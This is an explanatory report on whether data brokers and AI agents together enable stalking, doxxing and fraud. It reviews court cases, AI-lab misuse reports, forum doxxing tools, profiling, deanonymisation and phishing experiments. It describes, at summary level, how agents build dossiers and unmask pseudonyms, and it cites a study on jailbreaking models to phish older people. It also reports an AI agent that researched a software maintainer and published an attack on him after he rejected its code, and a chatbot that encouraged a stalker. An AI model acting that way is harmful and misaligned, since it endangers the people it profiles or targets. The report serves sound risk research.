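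Brett Dadig's case is better known for its AI element, although AI played a smaller part in it. Dadig, a would-be influencer from the Pittsburgh area, stalked 11 women in several states between May and November 2025. He was romantically interested in many of them, and several worked at gyms or fitness studios. He turned up at homes and workplaces, followed women, posted their names and locations, and threatened them on his podcast. A grand jury indicted him on 14 counts in December 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Whitehall Borough Resident Charged with Cyberstalking, Interstate Stalking and Threats* (2025).

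A Whitehall Borough resident pleaded guilty in March 2026 to 11 counts, including cyberstalking and interstate stalking. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking, Interstate Stalking* (2026) noted that the indictment described him as relying on a chatbot's advice while he was stalking women.

Court Watch's *ChatGPT told a violent stalker to embrace the haters, indictment says* reports that Dadig called ChatGPT his "therapist" and "best friend". He said it encouraged him to continue his podcast because hostile listeners would bring in money, told him he might meet his future wife at a gym, and advised him to keep messaging women and to visit places such as athletic communities. One of the women he stalked, who worked at a Pilates studio, moved out of her home and worked fewer hours because she was afraid of him.

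Much of this comes from what Dadig said on his podcast and social media, where he had reasons to present himself as a man with a mission. He pleaded guilty to the stalking and the threats, but the plea does not establish what the chatbot wrote or whether he would have stopped if it had objected. Gyms had been banning him for harassing women since the summer of 2024, well before the period covered by the plea.

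Neither the indictment, as Court Watch describes it, nor the department's announcement mentions ChatGPT finding an address or Dadig buying data. He mostly met the women or knew where they worked, so removing them from people-search sites might have made no difference. The case is evidence that a chatbot may reinforce a stalker's beliefs, which is a serious problem but a different one from AI profiling.

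### Fraud, extortion and surveillance in laboratories' reports

The frauds behind the Epsilon, KBM and Macromark cases relied on paper mail. Most of the evidence on fraud involving AI comes from the companies that make the models, which can examine accounts they suspect of misuse.

In an August 2025 report, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a criminal who used its coding agent to break into at least 17 organisations, including health-care providers and emergency services. The criminal threatened to publish the stolen data unless the victims paid. Claude went through the victims' financial records to help decide how much to demand, sometimes more than $500,000, and wrote ransom notes tailored to each victim. Another user had Claude sort data that malware had stolen from people's computers and use it to build profiles of the owners.

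Both cases involve an AI system profiling victims so that someone can exploit them. But the data were stolen from the victims' own computers, which can hold information that no broker sells. That information is more useful for extortion, because an organisation won't pay to suppress a list of names and addresses that anyone can buy.

OpenAI reported in February 2025 that it had closed ChatGPT accounts apparently connected to a romance scam run from Cambodia. The scammers used ChatGPT to translate and write messages to people they were courting online, which made it easier to keep up a conversation in another language. But the targets themselves supplied most of the useful personal information during the conversations.

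Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including a network of fake dating apps designed to defraud users. People who join a dating app enter their age, their location and what they are looking for, so whoever runs a fake one probably has less need to buy profiles of them. The company's overview of these cases does not mention data from brokers.

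Anthropic also found surveillance systems built to identify and monitor dissidents. According to *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), state-linked organisations, their contractors and commercial spyware vendors used Claude to build and run surveillance between January and July 2026, some of it aimed at dissidents and members of diaspora communities abroad. Three researchers at Citizen Lab, a Canadian group that investigates digital attacks on civil society, analysed the cases in October and called on AI companies to do more to notify people and preserve evidence. Their commentary adds useful interpretation but doesn't independently confirm the cases, which all come from Anthropic's report.

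The company tries to estimate "uplift", meaning how much more harm an attacker did with AI than they would have done without it, in speed, scale and depth. Measuring what broker data added would also require knowing where each fact came from. An AI laboratory is in a good position to find out because it may have records, which the police often lack, of the files a user uploaded and the pages an agent opened.

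Anthropic warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and were chosen because they were especially notable or new. A case in which a man asks a chatbot to help him find his former wife would probably be neither, so AI companies' reports could leave out the most common kind of misuse even if the companies detected it every day.

### Automated doxxing and an agent that attacked a critic

The clearest evidence that harassers are using AI agents to assemble profiles comes from an anonymous imageboard known for organised harassment of private people. Open Measures' *In 2026, New Threats Are Emerging on 6 Platforms* describes doxxing tools that the board's users have built since October 2025. One was advertised as a "fully autonomous" agent that compiles a report with identifying details once the user names a target.

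Antipov (2026), in *Доксинг по кнопке и без опыта*, a Russian-language news report from August on the same research, counts at least three such tools. The developers connected existing language models to databases of leaked account information and to search services, rather than training their own model. Forum users tried the first tool on real targets and suggested improvements, which its author gradually added. The tool advertised as autonomous followed in March 2026.

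The researchers found finished reports on at least four private individuals. They also saw people mention the tools on another harassment forum and in a Discord channel. Users only have to type a name, so they no longer need the practice and patience it takes to assemble a report by hand. Four reports is a small number, and the published accounts do not cover what happened to each person. A forum user's claim that a tool is "fully autonomous" is also partly an advertisement.

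Users warned that the language models could mix up people or invent details. Antipov notes that a false report can set off a campaign against someone unconnected to the intended target. A forum mob is less likely than a catalogue company to notice that it has the wrong person.

The tools draw on breached data, which hackers stole and other people collected, so the case has limited bearing on the legal market. Open Measures notes that removal services, which ask brokers to delete a customer's records, cannot delete data that has already leaked. Users of the forum had also combined old fragments, such as birthdays and the names of relatives, to identify new targets. Open Measures sells monitoring of such forums to corporate security teams, so it has an interest in treating the forums as important. Still, its account goes beyond a general warning by including specific tools and finished reports.

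Breached data can originate with a broker. In 2024 hackers leaked a huge collection of records from National Public Data, a background-check company, including names, addresses and Social Security numbers. A file like that starts as broker data and ends up in the kind of collection that these tools search. Breached data in the forum's reports could therefore have come from a broker originally, though no published account traces any of it back to one.

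In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a popular software library for drawing charts, rejected code that an AI agent had submitted. By Shambaugh's account, the agent then looked into his past work, searched the web for more about him and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. The agent's anonymous operator later said they had not told it to do so.

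Shambaugh's case involved his reputation, and the agent could work from his public coding record and whatever else he had online. A broker's list of his relatives or old addresses would have added nothing to an argument about software. Such data might matter in another case, since an agent looking for material to use against a critic could use a people-search listing as easily as a blog. Nobody has documented an agent using a listing this way on its own initiative.

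In November, Matias (2026), a researcher in the field, linked to Shambaugh's account and asked whether anyone was collecting examples of AI agents used for harassment and intimidation. Matias expected both deliberate and unintended harassment of this sort to become more common. The question suggests there was no well-known collection of such cases, so a count of published examples mostly reflects which victims wrote about their experiences.

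404 Media's podcast episode *Ring Is Just Getting Started* (2026) includes a report that Grok, xAI's chatbot, revealed the legal name of a sex worker who performs under a pseudonym. Linking a performer's pseudonym to their legal name can be more dangerous than revealing their address, because a stalker can use the legal name to find the address on a people-search site. The episode's published summary does not give the source of the name.

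### How many cases show both

The table separates what the public evidence documents from what people have inferred.

| Case | Broker or people-search data | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Amy Boyer, 1999 | Documented: orders, prices and dates | None |
| Mail fraud against older people, cases settled by 2021 | Documented: brokers sold the lists | None reported |
| Esther Salas's family, 2020 | Suspected; source of the address not established | None reported |
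| Minnesota legislators, 2025 | List of brokers found; use not established | None reported |
| James Florence, to 2024 | Alerts about two women on an unnamed aggregator | Chatbots given a different woman's details |
| Brett Dadig, 2025 | None reported | Chatbot gave encouragement and advice |
| Extortion and profiling, 2025 | None reported; data stolen | Documented by the laboratory |
| Fake dating apps and surveillance, 2026 | Not mentioned in the laboratory's overview | Documented by the laboratory |
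| Imageboard doxxing tools, 2025–26 | Breached data; original source unknown | Documented, with at least four finished reports |
| Scott Shambaugh, 2026 | None reported | Agent researched and attacked him |
| Pseudonymous performer, 2026 | No source stated | Chatbot produced the legal name |

None of these cases includes evidence that broker data and AI were used together against the same person. Only Florence's prosecution has evidence of both, and the alerts and chatbots in that case concerned different women. Futurism's test of Grok, which Sherman discussed, connected the chatbot's answers to a data broker, but journalists ran the test and there was no known attack.

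This record is weaker than one would expect from the warnings about AI and data brokers, but it doesn't show that using the two together is rare. In most of these cases, investigators had no particular reason to establish where each fact came from. To prove stalking, a prosecutor has to show what the defendant did and intended, and can often do so without tracing an address to its source.

Court records also lag behind the technology. Florence created his first chatbot in about September 2023, but his agreed statement of facts did not become public until April 2025. Agents that can carry out a long search with little supervision are newer, so stalkers who began using them in 2026 may not appear in court records until 2027 or later.

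### Frequency, cause and untraced harm

Surveys suggest that many stalking cases never reach the public record. A 1998 national survey cited by Dalianis found that about one million women and 371,000 men were stalked each year in the United States. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics estimated that 3.4 million people aged 16 or over, or 1.3% of that population, were stalked in 2019, and that only 29% of them had reported it to the police. The two surveys used different definitions and questions, so their totals are not directly comparable.

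As an illustration, suppose people-search data made a difference in one in every thousand of those 3.4 million cases, or 3,400 people a year. If the same 29% reported it, fewer than 1,000 cases would reach the police, and the source of the data would be recorded only if the police asked where the stalker got it, found out and wrote it down. Neither survey figure measures how often stalkers use brokers, and the handful of published cases would be consistent with this rate or with one a hundred times lower.

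Doxxing is harder still to count. SafeHome.org, a website that reviews home-security products, has estimated that about 4% of American adults, or 11 million people, have been doxxed at some point. Results from a commercial survey like this depend heavily on how respondents understand the word "doxxing", and a lifetime figure cannot be compared with the number of people stalked in one year. People who find their address on a hostile forum also may not know whether it came from a broker, a former friend or a leaked shopping account.

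Most stalking victims know their stalker, and a former partner often already knows the victim's workplace, family and habits. Data brokers may matter most after the victim has moved away, when the stalker's own knowledge is out of date. A people-search listing adds almost nothing to what a man knows about a woman he lives with and threatens, but a year after she leaves, it could provide the only information he still needs to find her. An average estimate of how much broker data contributes to stalking would therefore be misleading if applied to every victim.

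To show that a listing caused an attack, one would need to know not only that the stalker looked at it but also whether he could have found the address another way, how long that would have taken, and whether the delay would have changed anything. The Boyer record comes closest to answering these questions, because it shows a failed search, a second payment and the discovery that followed. In the AI cases, the equivalent evidence would be a log of what the model supplied and what the user already knew. Dadig's podcasts contain a good deal about how he felt about ChatGPT's advice but much less about whether it changed where he went.

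The published cases also over-represent offenders who are careless or talkative. Dadig broadcast his dealings with ChatGPT, and the imageboard's developers discussed their tools on a forum that researchers could read. Someone who only asks an agent for one address may leave nothing for the victim to find. If the profile is wrong, the person harmed might never learn that software confused them with someone else.

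Some harm comes from people's efforts to avoid being found. EPIC's *Data Broker Harms* describes domestic violence survivors who may decide against renting or buying a home because the transaction could put their address in records that brokers copy. Some stay with friends or in temporary housing, and some may even choose homelessness. Others may avoid going to court or requesting services that require personal details. EPIC gives no figures for these harms, and police records would not supply them, because many of these cases involve no new offence.

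## Experiments in which AI agents profile real people

Recorded cases rarely show how much a harasser knew before using an AI system. In an experiment, researchers control what information the agent starts with and can ask the person it investigated which findings are true. However, the subjects are unusual because they have all agreed to be investigated, which someone hiding from a former partner probably would not do.

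In *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying* (2023), the security researcher Bruce Schneier argued that the need for human labour had always limited spying and that AI would change this. A client had to pay a detective for every hour, so spying on most people was not worth the expense. Several teams have now measured how much the same work costs when an AI agent does it.

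### How a profiling agent works

The agent in *Profiling for Pennies* starts with a person's full name and affiliation, such as a university, because a stranger can easily get both. Its searches return far more pages than it can use, many of them about other people, so it filters out the irrelevant ones in several stages. It then checks each new fact against what it already has. If two pages contradict each other, one may be out of date or describe someone else with the same name. Facts that pass this check go into the profile, and the agent can use new details, such as a former employer, in further searches.

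The checking step is much like a broker's identity resolution. A broker's software compares fields such as surnames and phone numbers. A language model can also compare sentences, so a remark in a newsletter about a colleague's move from another city may be enough to link two records that share no phone number or address.

Some facts, such as an email address on a staff page, take only a search to find, but others have to be inferred. A blogger who complains about waiting for a "hook turn" probably lives in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre, even if the blog never names the city. An agent can also combine pages that reveal little separately. In the researchers' example, a student posts a conference's acceptance email with the name hidden and mentions that it is a first paper. Another post praises the food near campus, and the platform displays the student's city. If that city has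 only one university, the conference's public list of papers may contain only one plausible author.

In the team's tests, more than 90% of the facts the agent reported were correct, and it did better than human analysts. Each profile took under ten minutes and cost less than $3. Because an agent could score high on accuracy by reporting only a few innocuous facts, the researchers also considered how many facts it found and how sensitive they were.

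The researchers assume that the stranger takes the name and affiliation from a public site that lists academics and their papers, such as Google Scholar or OpenReview. Academics are about the easiest people to profile this way. They publish under their full names, and their papers usually give an employer and often an email address. Many keep a personal website with a CV that lists every job since university, and academic search engines gather their papers on one page. Universities also publish news items about prizes and scholarships, which they rarely want to delete. A name and an affiliation therefore largely identify the person before the agent begins. The same agent would find far less about a care worker with a common name and private social media accounts, and would have to rule out many more people with the same name, so the accuracy and the $3 price should not be applied to the general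 population.

Casoria and Romano (2026), in *Social-HUMINT*, tested how well language models read social media, using participants' own public data. Their system extracted facts that people had stated with an F1 score of 97.3%, a measure that falls when the system invents or misses facts. Its inferences about traits people had not stated scored 4.73 out of 5. The system also predicted better than chance how participants would rank personalised approaches, though a high ranking does not show that a participant would fall for a scam.

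Older software that relied on fixed rules or on spotting names did much worse on both tasks. Reading a person's page correctly is therefore no longer much of an obstacle. AI agents can still misidentify whose page it is, and such errors were among the strangest in the next experiment.

### Dossiers on about 140 volunteers

Paleka and colleagues published a larger test in December 2026. According to Antipov, about 140 people agreed to let an agent investigate them. The agent started with each person's name and enough other information to distinguish them from people with the same name. It then wrote a dossier on each person. The dossiers averaged 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100 each.

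The 89 volunteers who read their whole dossier and answered a questionnaire rated its accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average. About 80% said it contained at least one fact they considered extremely hard to find, and the median volunteer was surprised by 11 findings. But only 27% thought that disclosure could do a great deal of harm. The other 50 or so volunteers may have felt differently, since someone who gives up on a long dossier might have found it boring, inaccurate or upsetting.

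The agent worked out one man's home address from his email domain, which abbreviated the street name and included the house number. He said he did not think the address was "recorded anywhere on the internet". The agent also linked a volunteer to her father, a colonel, although neither had ever written publicly about the relationship. Another dossier described how a volunteer's father had disappeared from the family home, which most of the volunteer's friends did not know.

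US people-search sites can supply an address or a father's name for many Americans, but they mainly cover people in the United States, and the email domain in the published example was Swiss. No broker lists a father's disappearance in a standard field, so the agent had to find an account of it and recognise whose father it concerned.

The median volunteer guessed that a person would need 30 hours to produce a similar dossier, and 12% doubted that a specialist could do it at all. Professionals in the study charged an average of $72 an hour, so 30 hours would cost about $2,200, or 22 times the price of the dossier. Volunteers can judge whether a statement about their own family is true, but few of them know how long an investigation takes.

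### The agent against three investigators

The researchers also tested the cost directly. They hired three professional investigators and wrote 88 questions about seven of the volunteers, covering family, relationships, homes and other personal details. The investigators could use their usual tools, including paid databases and AI services.

| Who investigated | Correct answers | Average cost per investigation |
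|---|---|---|
| Investigators, working for about four hours | 55% | $284 |
| Agent, small budget | About 55% | $16 |
| Agent, larger budget | 78% | $70 |

The agent matched the investigators at about one-eighteenth of the cost, close to the ratio implied by the volunteers' guesses. The investigators' $284 is almost exactly the price of four hours' work, so it probably leaves out most of what they pay for their databases. Including those subscriptions would make the agent even cheaper by comparison.

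The 88 questions covered seven people, with 12 or 13 questions each, so the agent paid about $2.30 for each correct answer on the small budget. The additional answers it found with the larger budget cost about $19 each, because it had already answered the easier questions. That was still less than half the investigators' average of $41. The agent also answered 15 questions that none of the three investigators could answer.

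But each of the seven volunteers accounted for a seventh of the score, so a different group could have changed the gap between 55% and 78% considerably. The rules also put the investigators at a disadvantage, because they could not interview anyone, visit a place or use some of their usual online sources. Questioning people can reveal facts that no web page contains. In the Boyer case, a lie told over the telephone produced the address that a search had failed to find. The experiment is good evidence that agents have made online research much cheaper, but weaker evidence that they are better investigators.

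### Errors

Nearly 97% of the volunteers found at least one mistake in their dossier. When the researchers examined 20 dossiers in detail, about 3% of the statements were false, and nobody could determine whether another 2% were true. These results are compatible because a dossier with 115 statements would have a 97% chance of containing at least one mistake if each statement had a 3% chance of being false, and a text of 12,800 words can easily contain more than 115 statements.

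The agent mistook a family cat's Facebook page for the profile of a volunteer's sister. It also falsely accused a volunteer of exaggerating their achievements, which the volunteer said could end a career. According to *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, 13% of the false statements that people assessed could have done serious harm. If a dossier had 200 statements, about six would be false, and at that rate an average of about 0.8 of them could do serious harm.

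A reader cannot easily find the false material among the roughly 190 true statements. These errors are in some ways more dangerous than the blanks and contradictions in a broker's list, because a buyer can see that such a list is poor, while the false accusation about a volunteer's career was written in fluent prose and surrounded by accurate details.

Still, the agent was far more accurate than the brokers' advertising attributes that Facebook users assessed in 2019, although many of those attributes were guesses about consumer habits. An agent that reads what a person and their friends have written may already be a better source for understanding that person than a marketing file.

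### Decoys and the volunteers' views on refusal

Paleka and colleagues tried to protect one volunteer by planting false information. According to 爱范儿, the volunteer thanked an invented girlfriend in a paper's acknowledgements, changed a birth year and home town on social media, and altered the dates of an internship on LinkedIn. These changes were easy to reverse and unlikely to attract anyone else's attention.

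The agent compared the claims with other sources and reported that the volunteer seemed to be using deliberate, mild obfuscation. Only the claim about a girlfriend had any effect. It made the agent spend an extra 5% of its budget on checking, which would be about $5 for a $100 dossier. Anyone who read the dossier could also tell from the obfuscation that the volunteer had something to protect.

The test involved only one person, who apparently had enough genuine information online to expose the false details. Decoys might work better for someone with hardly any online record, because the agent would have less to compare them with. They might also work better against a low-cost agent that stops at the first plausible answer. But the people who most need protection may be unable to plant decoys safely, since a false address could send a stalker to someone else's home.

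In the final questionnaire, after participants had just read thousands of words about their own private lives, 42% thought that AI assistants should usually refuse to profile people, 14% thought they should usually help, and 44% chose neither. Some participants may have hesitated to favor refusal because checking a landlord or a new business partner is also a kind of profiling. The researchers withheld the details of their agent and called on AI companies to test models for invasive investigation before release, as they already do for hacking.

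### Finding the person behind a pseudonym

An agent can also work in the opposite direction, from a person's writing to their name. Lermen and colleagues tested this on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They summarised each user's posts, removed names, handles and personal links, and gave the result to an agent with web search. The agent correctly identified 226 people and named the wrong person 25 times. In nearly all the remaining cases it declined to guess. Each attempt cost $1 to $4.

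These users had never tried to hide, and the researchers acknowledge that most pseudonymous accounts would be harder to identify. For ethical reasons, they avoided unmasking anyone on the forum who really was pseudonymous, but they did test the agent on partly redacted interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published. It appeared to identify nine of 33 scientists who had discussed their past research. *AgentDoxx* (2026) describes a similar attempt on all 1,250 interviews in the collection, most of them with non-scientists.

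| Whom the agent tried to identify | People | Correct matches | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum users who had linked to LinkedIn | 338 | 226 | 67% |
| Scientists who had discussed their past research | 33 | 9 | 27% |
| Everyone in the interview collection | 1,250 | 43 | 3.4% |

The agents and methods differed, and researchers had to judge the interview matches themselves because no answer key existed. Still, the drop from 67% to 3.4% is a reason for caution about the headline results. A lower success rate also makes each match more expensive. At $1 to $4 an attempt, each correct match among the forum users cost between $1.50 and $6. If attempts on the 1,250 interviews had cost the same, each verified match would have cost between $29 and $116.

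Lermen and colleagues also built a more controlled system, which matched forum accounts to a fixed set of LinkedIn profiles. A language model turned a user's posts into a description, the software found the profiles with the most similar descriptions, and a model then compared the best candidates and rated its confidence in the match. The researchers set the threshold for reporting a match so that 99% of reported matches were correct. At that threshold, the system found 45.1% of the true matches, compared with 0.1% for an older statistical method adapted from one that had identified Netflix users from their film ratings. Without the comparison step, the system found 4.4%.

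In this experiment, however, every forum user had a profile in the set. Someone trying to unmask a critic may not know whether the critic's profile is in the set they are searching. If 1,000 accounts all had a match, the system would identify about 451 correctly and five incorrectly. If only ten of the 1,000 had a match and the system still made five mistakes, it would identify four or five people correctly, so about half of its identifications would name the wrong person.

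The experiments stopped once they had found the name behind an account. In the United States, someone intent on harassment could then use that name to buy the person's address from a people-search site, a kind of purchase that predates AI agents by decades.

### From a face to an address

I-XRAY, a 2024 demonstration by two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, used camera glasses to identify strangers and look up their personal details. The glasses streamed video to a computer, where software picked out faces and sent them to a public face-search engine. The engine returned web pages with similar photographs. A language model read the pages and worked out the person's likely name, and the program looked the name up on a people-search site. It then sent details such as a home address, a phone number and relatives' names to the wearer's phone. In their video, the students used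 what they had found to talk to strangers as if they already knew them.

I-XRAY was not really an agent by the definition used for the other experiments, because it followed a fixed sequence of steps and used a language model mainly to extract a name from untidy web pages. The students published no code, and they told people how to opt out of the face-search and people-search services it used. Their video cannot show how often the system would fail or name the wrong person, because they chose the examples.

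The demonstration is still the clearest example of broker data providing something that the AI did not. Without the people-search site, the wearer would have had a name and some web pages but no address. The wearer could perhaps have found the address in property records or by following the person home, but either would have taken more time, and following the person would have carried some risk of being noticed.

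### When research on a victim pays

The fall in cost matters most to someone who attacks for money. An attack is profitable on average when

*p × G > C*

where *p* is the probability that it succeeds, *G* is the gain from a success and *C* is the cost of trying. Suppose that one in twenty targets falls for a fraud and each of them loses $2,000. The expected gain is 0.05 × $2,000, or $100 per target. The table applies this invented example to the prices in the experiments and ignores all other costs.

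| Cost of research per target | Average profit or loss | Success rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| $284, a professional investigator | Loss of $184 | 14.2% |
| $100, a long dossier | Nothing | 5% |
| $70, the agent with a larger budget | Profit of $30 | 3.5% |
| $16, the agent with a small budget | Profit of $84 | 0.8% |
| Under $3, *Profiling for Pennies* | Profit of at least $97 | 0.15% |

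A fraudster targeting 1,000 people would lose $184,000 by hiring investigators but make $84,000 by using the $16 agent. Cheap research could therefore expose people who were previously unprofitable to investigate. Fraudsters would probably rarely want the long dossier, since most of its 12,800 words would add nothing to a short deceptive message.

This calculation overstates the value of the agent's research, because it attributes every success to it. Some people would fall for an ordinary message that cost almost nothing to send. If 1% of targets did, a fraudster who gains $2,000 from each success would make $20 per target without any research. Raising the success rate to 5% would add $80 per target, well above the $16 cost of a profile, but raising it to 1.5% would add only $10. The profile is worthwhile only if it raises the success rate by more than 0.8 percentage points. Profiling experiments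 cannot show whether it does, because nobody in them tries to deceive the volunteers.

In a real fraud, the criminal also has to send the messages, reply to the people who respond, move the money and avoid arrest. Most of this work increases with the number of victims, and cheaper profiles don't reduce it. An AI company might close the criminal's account after the first few hundred searches.

The same arithmetic suggests that brokers could make an agent profitable by helping a fraudster choose whom to research, a role the experiments could not detect. If only 0.5% of the general public would fall for the fraud, the expected gain is $10 per person, so spending $16 on each person loses money. But if the fraudster buys a list of people who have answered similar letters before, at 20 cents a name, and 5% of them fall for it, the expected gain rises to $100 per person, or $83.80 after paying for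 the list and the agent.

Researchers chose the people to be profiled in these studies, so the studies did not include the stage of selecting targets. The brokers in the mail-fraud prosecutions did that work long before AI agents could profile the people they selected. A 20-cent record pays for itself if it raises the success rate by just a hundredth of a percentage point, which makes the broker's list a far better bargain than the agent. A rational fraudster would probably buy the list first and use the agent only on the most promising names.

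The calculation of average return does not apply to a stalker with one victim, who may be willing to spend whatever he has. Liam Youens paid $204 for information about Amy Boyer. An agent that could have done the job for $16 would have saved him $188, but the higher price did not stop him. Many people-search sites now show an address for a few dollars or for free.

An agent could still help a stalker by succeeding where an ordinary search fails. The rise from 55% to 78% of questions answered matters more here than the fall in price. A stalker who uses an agent also doesn't have to explain himself to a human investigator, who might become suspicious. Nobody in these studies was hiding from the person doing the search, so we can't tell much from the results about how well an agent would find someone who was.

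Harassment forums fall between fraud and stalking. Their users pick many targets and may quickly lose interest in any of them, so a report that costs a few dollars and takes no effort could lead them to pursue people they would otherwise have ignored. Governments can operate on a larger scale, and Paleka and colleagues warn about them in particular. At $100 per dossier, a state that wants to watch 100,000 critics would pay about $10 million. Thirty hours of human work on each person would cost about $216 million at the investigators' rate.

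### Whether broker data made a difference

The agent built by Paleka and colleagues used only sources that "anyone can query online". Antipov lists public registers, commercial databases and services that search past leaks among these sources, and 爱范儿 also mentions data-lookup services that anyone can buy. Some of the agent's success may therefore have come from paid or stolen data.

| Study | What the system started with | Broker, people-search or other paid data | Comparison with those data removed |
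|---|---|---|---|
| Paleka and colleagues | A name and identifying details | Commercial lookup services, according to press accounts | None reported |
| *Profiling for Pennies* | A name and an affiliation | None described; public web sources | None reported |
| Lermen and colleagues | Posts or interviews without a name | None described; web search and LinkedIn profiles | None reported |
| *AgentDoxx* | Interviews without a name | None described; web search | None reported |
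| Casoria and Romano | Participants' public social media | None described | None reported |
| I-XRAY | A photograph of a face | A people-search site supplied the address | None |

An experiment marked "None described" may still have used broker data, because a web search can turn up free people-search listings. Where an agent did use a paid source, that source may have contributed little. Without a comparison, nobody can tell how much each source contributed to the agent's 78%.

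In the contest, the investigators answered only 55% of the questions in four hours, even though they could use their own paid databases. This is weak evidence that access to commercial records was not the main obstacle. The agent's advantage more likely came from reading many pages and noticing connections between them. But the questions covered relationships and family history as well as addresses, and a database that is excellent for American addresses might be of little use for a volunteer in Switzerland.

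The controlled system that Lermen and colleagues built is a useful model for a better test. They kept the data the same and changed the method, and showed that using a language model to compare candidates raised the share of matches from 4.4% to 45.1%. A test of brokers would vary the data while using the same agent. In their web-search experiments, the researchers found it hard to separate the search engine's contribution from the agent's because they couldn't see how the search engine worked.

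Budgets would also need to stay the same. An agent without broker data might find the same address by a longer route, in which case broker data would reduce the cost of the search without improving its accuracy. If a broker's listing cut the cost of finding an address from $16 to $1, the saving would not appear in a table of correct answers. That saving would matter to a fraudster with 10,000 targets but hardly at all to a stalker with one.

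Experiments would need to test leaked data separately, because a law that bans the sale of addresses could remove them from legal brokers while leaving old copies in criminal collections. If, for example, an agent found 70% of addresses with every source, 65% without legal brokers and 30% without brokers or leaks, removing the legal listings would look almost useless, even though the leaked files might have originally come from a broker. An experiment that treated all purchased data as one source would not show the difference between removing only the legal listings and removing the leaks too.

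Researchers would get a clearer result by blocking the relevant sources in the agent's tools than by asking brokers to delete the records, because deleted information can survive elsewhere. *Profiling for Pennies* reports cases in which AI search features still displayed profiles, some with phone numbers, after people had deleted the original posts. A volunteer who opted out of every broker might therefore still be easy to find through a copy, and the researchers would not know which source remained.

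The choice of volunteers matters at least as much. A test on academics would probably show that broker data contributed little, even if brokers were the main source for most other people. A fair sample would include people with common names, people who post nothing and people who have recently moved. A good experiment would also record results for addresses separately from those for jobs, relatives and beliefs, since an overall accuracy score could stay high even if the agent failed to find the address a stalker wanted.

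Phone-location data could add the most to a profile, because the open web has no close substitute for a record of where somebody sleeps, works and goes to the doctor. Lermen and colleagues cite earlier research in which four points in space and time singled out 95% of people in a mobile-phone dataset. A few dated photographs or posts could supply such points, and agents are good at collecting them. None of the agents in these studies received a location broker's file to match those points against.

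## Experiments on phishing and persuasion with personal data

A cheap profile helps a fraudster only if it makes the message more effective. In experiments, researchers have sent people phishing emails, befriended them under false identities and argued politics with them, sometimes using personal facts about them and sometimes not.

People who cite these trials often mix up three questions: whether AI writes more effective messages than a person does; whether a message with personal facts works better than a generic one, whoever writes it; and whether the facts that brokers sell work as well as those that people and their employers post online. The third question matters most for judging data brokers, and researchers have studied it least.

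### Clicks on phishing emails

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited 101 people, mostly around universities, for *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). The participants expected to receive targeted marketing emails. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups and recorded who clicked a link.

| Group | Basis of the email | Clicked |
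|---|---|---|
| Control | Existing spam, lightly adapted | 12% |
| Human experts | One message written for the whole group | 54% |
| AI agent | A profile of each person from a web search | 54% |
| AI agent with human corrections | A profile of each person from a web search | 56% |

The gap between 12% and 54% is weaker evidence for the effect of AI and personal data than it looks, because the control message differed from the AI's emails in topic and quality as well as in personal detail. It was old spam that the researchers had toned down until email programs stopped blocking it. The experts' email is a better comparison. Everyone in that group got the same invitation to do research, and it worked as well as emails based on each person's projects and interests, so knowing that the recipients were students and researchers was apparently enough.

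Each group had only about 25 people, so one more click would have raised a group's click rate by four percentage points, and the trial could easily have missed a real advantage from researching each recipient. Among the people who explained their reaction, about 40% in the AI groups said that personalisation had made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the experts' group. The experts also had an unusually uniform audience of academics, and a single invitation would probably not appeal to 25 people chosen at random.

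The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (Heiding, 2026), covers the same 101 people, so it isn't a second trial.

Another widely repeated figure, 46.67%, comes from *When LLMs Go Online* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave AI agents an email address and had them search the web for its owner and write that person a phishing email. They never sent the emails. Sixty people read messages in an online survey, and a "click" was an answer on the form, so the figure represents at most 28 people predicting their own behaviour. The abstract gives the figure as a rise in the click rate, but the main text gives it as the share of participants who clicked. Survey respondents read an email more carefully than they would on a busy morning, but they also risk nothing by saying they would click.

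The best evidence on the use of personal facts in phishing comes from *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), a field trial with about 7,700 people at a university, run as part of its phishing-awareness training. Software searched the web for each person's email address and read the first five results. Language models running on local machines then used what it found to write a short profile and an email. Generic emails drew clicks from 3.9% of recipients, with no real difference between those written by people and those written by models. Emails personalised by the models drew clicks from 10.0% of recipients, and emails personalised by hand drew clicks from 24.2%.

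Personal facts clearly made the emails in this trial more effective, but having AI write them did not. People's personalised emails outperformed the models' by 14.2 percentage points, more than twice the 6.1-point gap between the models' personalised and generic emails. How well the writer used the facts therefore mattered at least as much as having them. The researchers chose openly available models and did not try to optimise them, so a current leading model would probably close some of the gap.

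Only some of the people who click on a phishing email lose money. If one in twenty lost $2,000, the 6.1 extra clicks per hundred emails would be worth about $6 per recipient. That is around 200 times the three cents that Czybik and colleagues spent on each email, but less than the $16 cost of a profile from the agent that competed with the investigators. The $16 profile would be worth buying only if more than 13% of the extra clickers lost $2,000, or if the fuller profile produced a much better email than the three-cent one.

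*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) tested 108 older volunteers from two groups in California, in collaboration with Reuters journalists. Each volunteer received one to three AI-written emails, 268 in all. Twelve people clicked, or 11% of the volunteers. Per email, the click rate was 4.5%, close to the rate for generic emails in the university trial.

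Those emails came from templates aimed at older people in general, so the trial did not test whether personal facts help. It also had no younger recipients or human-written emails for comparison. It does show that AI text written for a whole age group can deceive some people in that group. To send such text, an attacker would need little more than a list of older people's email addresses, which brokers sell for cents a name. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails and got several within a few days, which may have made them more careful than usual. One who clicked, an 85-year-old retired physician, had recently almost lost money in a real scam before his bank declined the payment.

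### Why a true detail makes a lie believable

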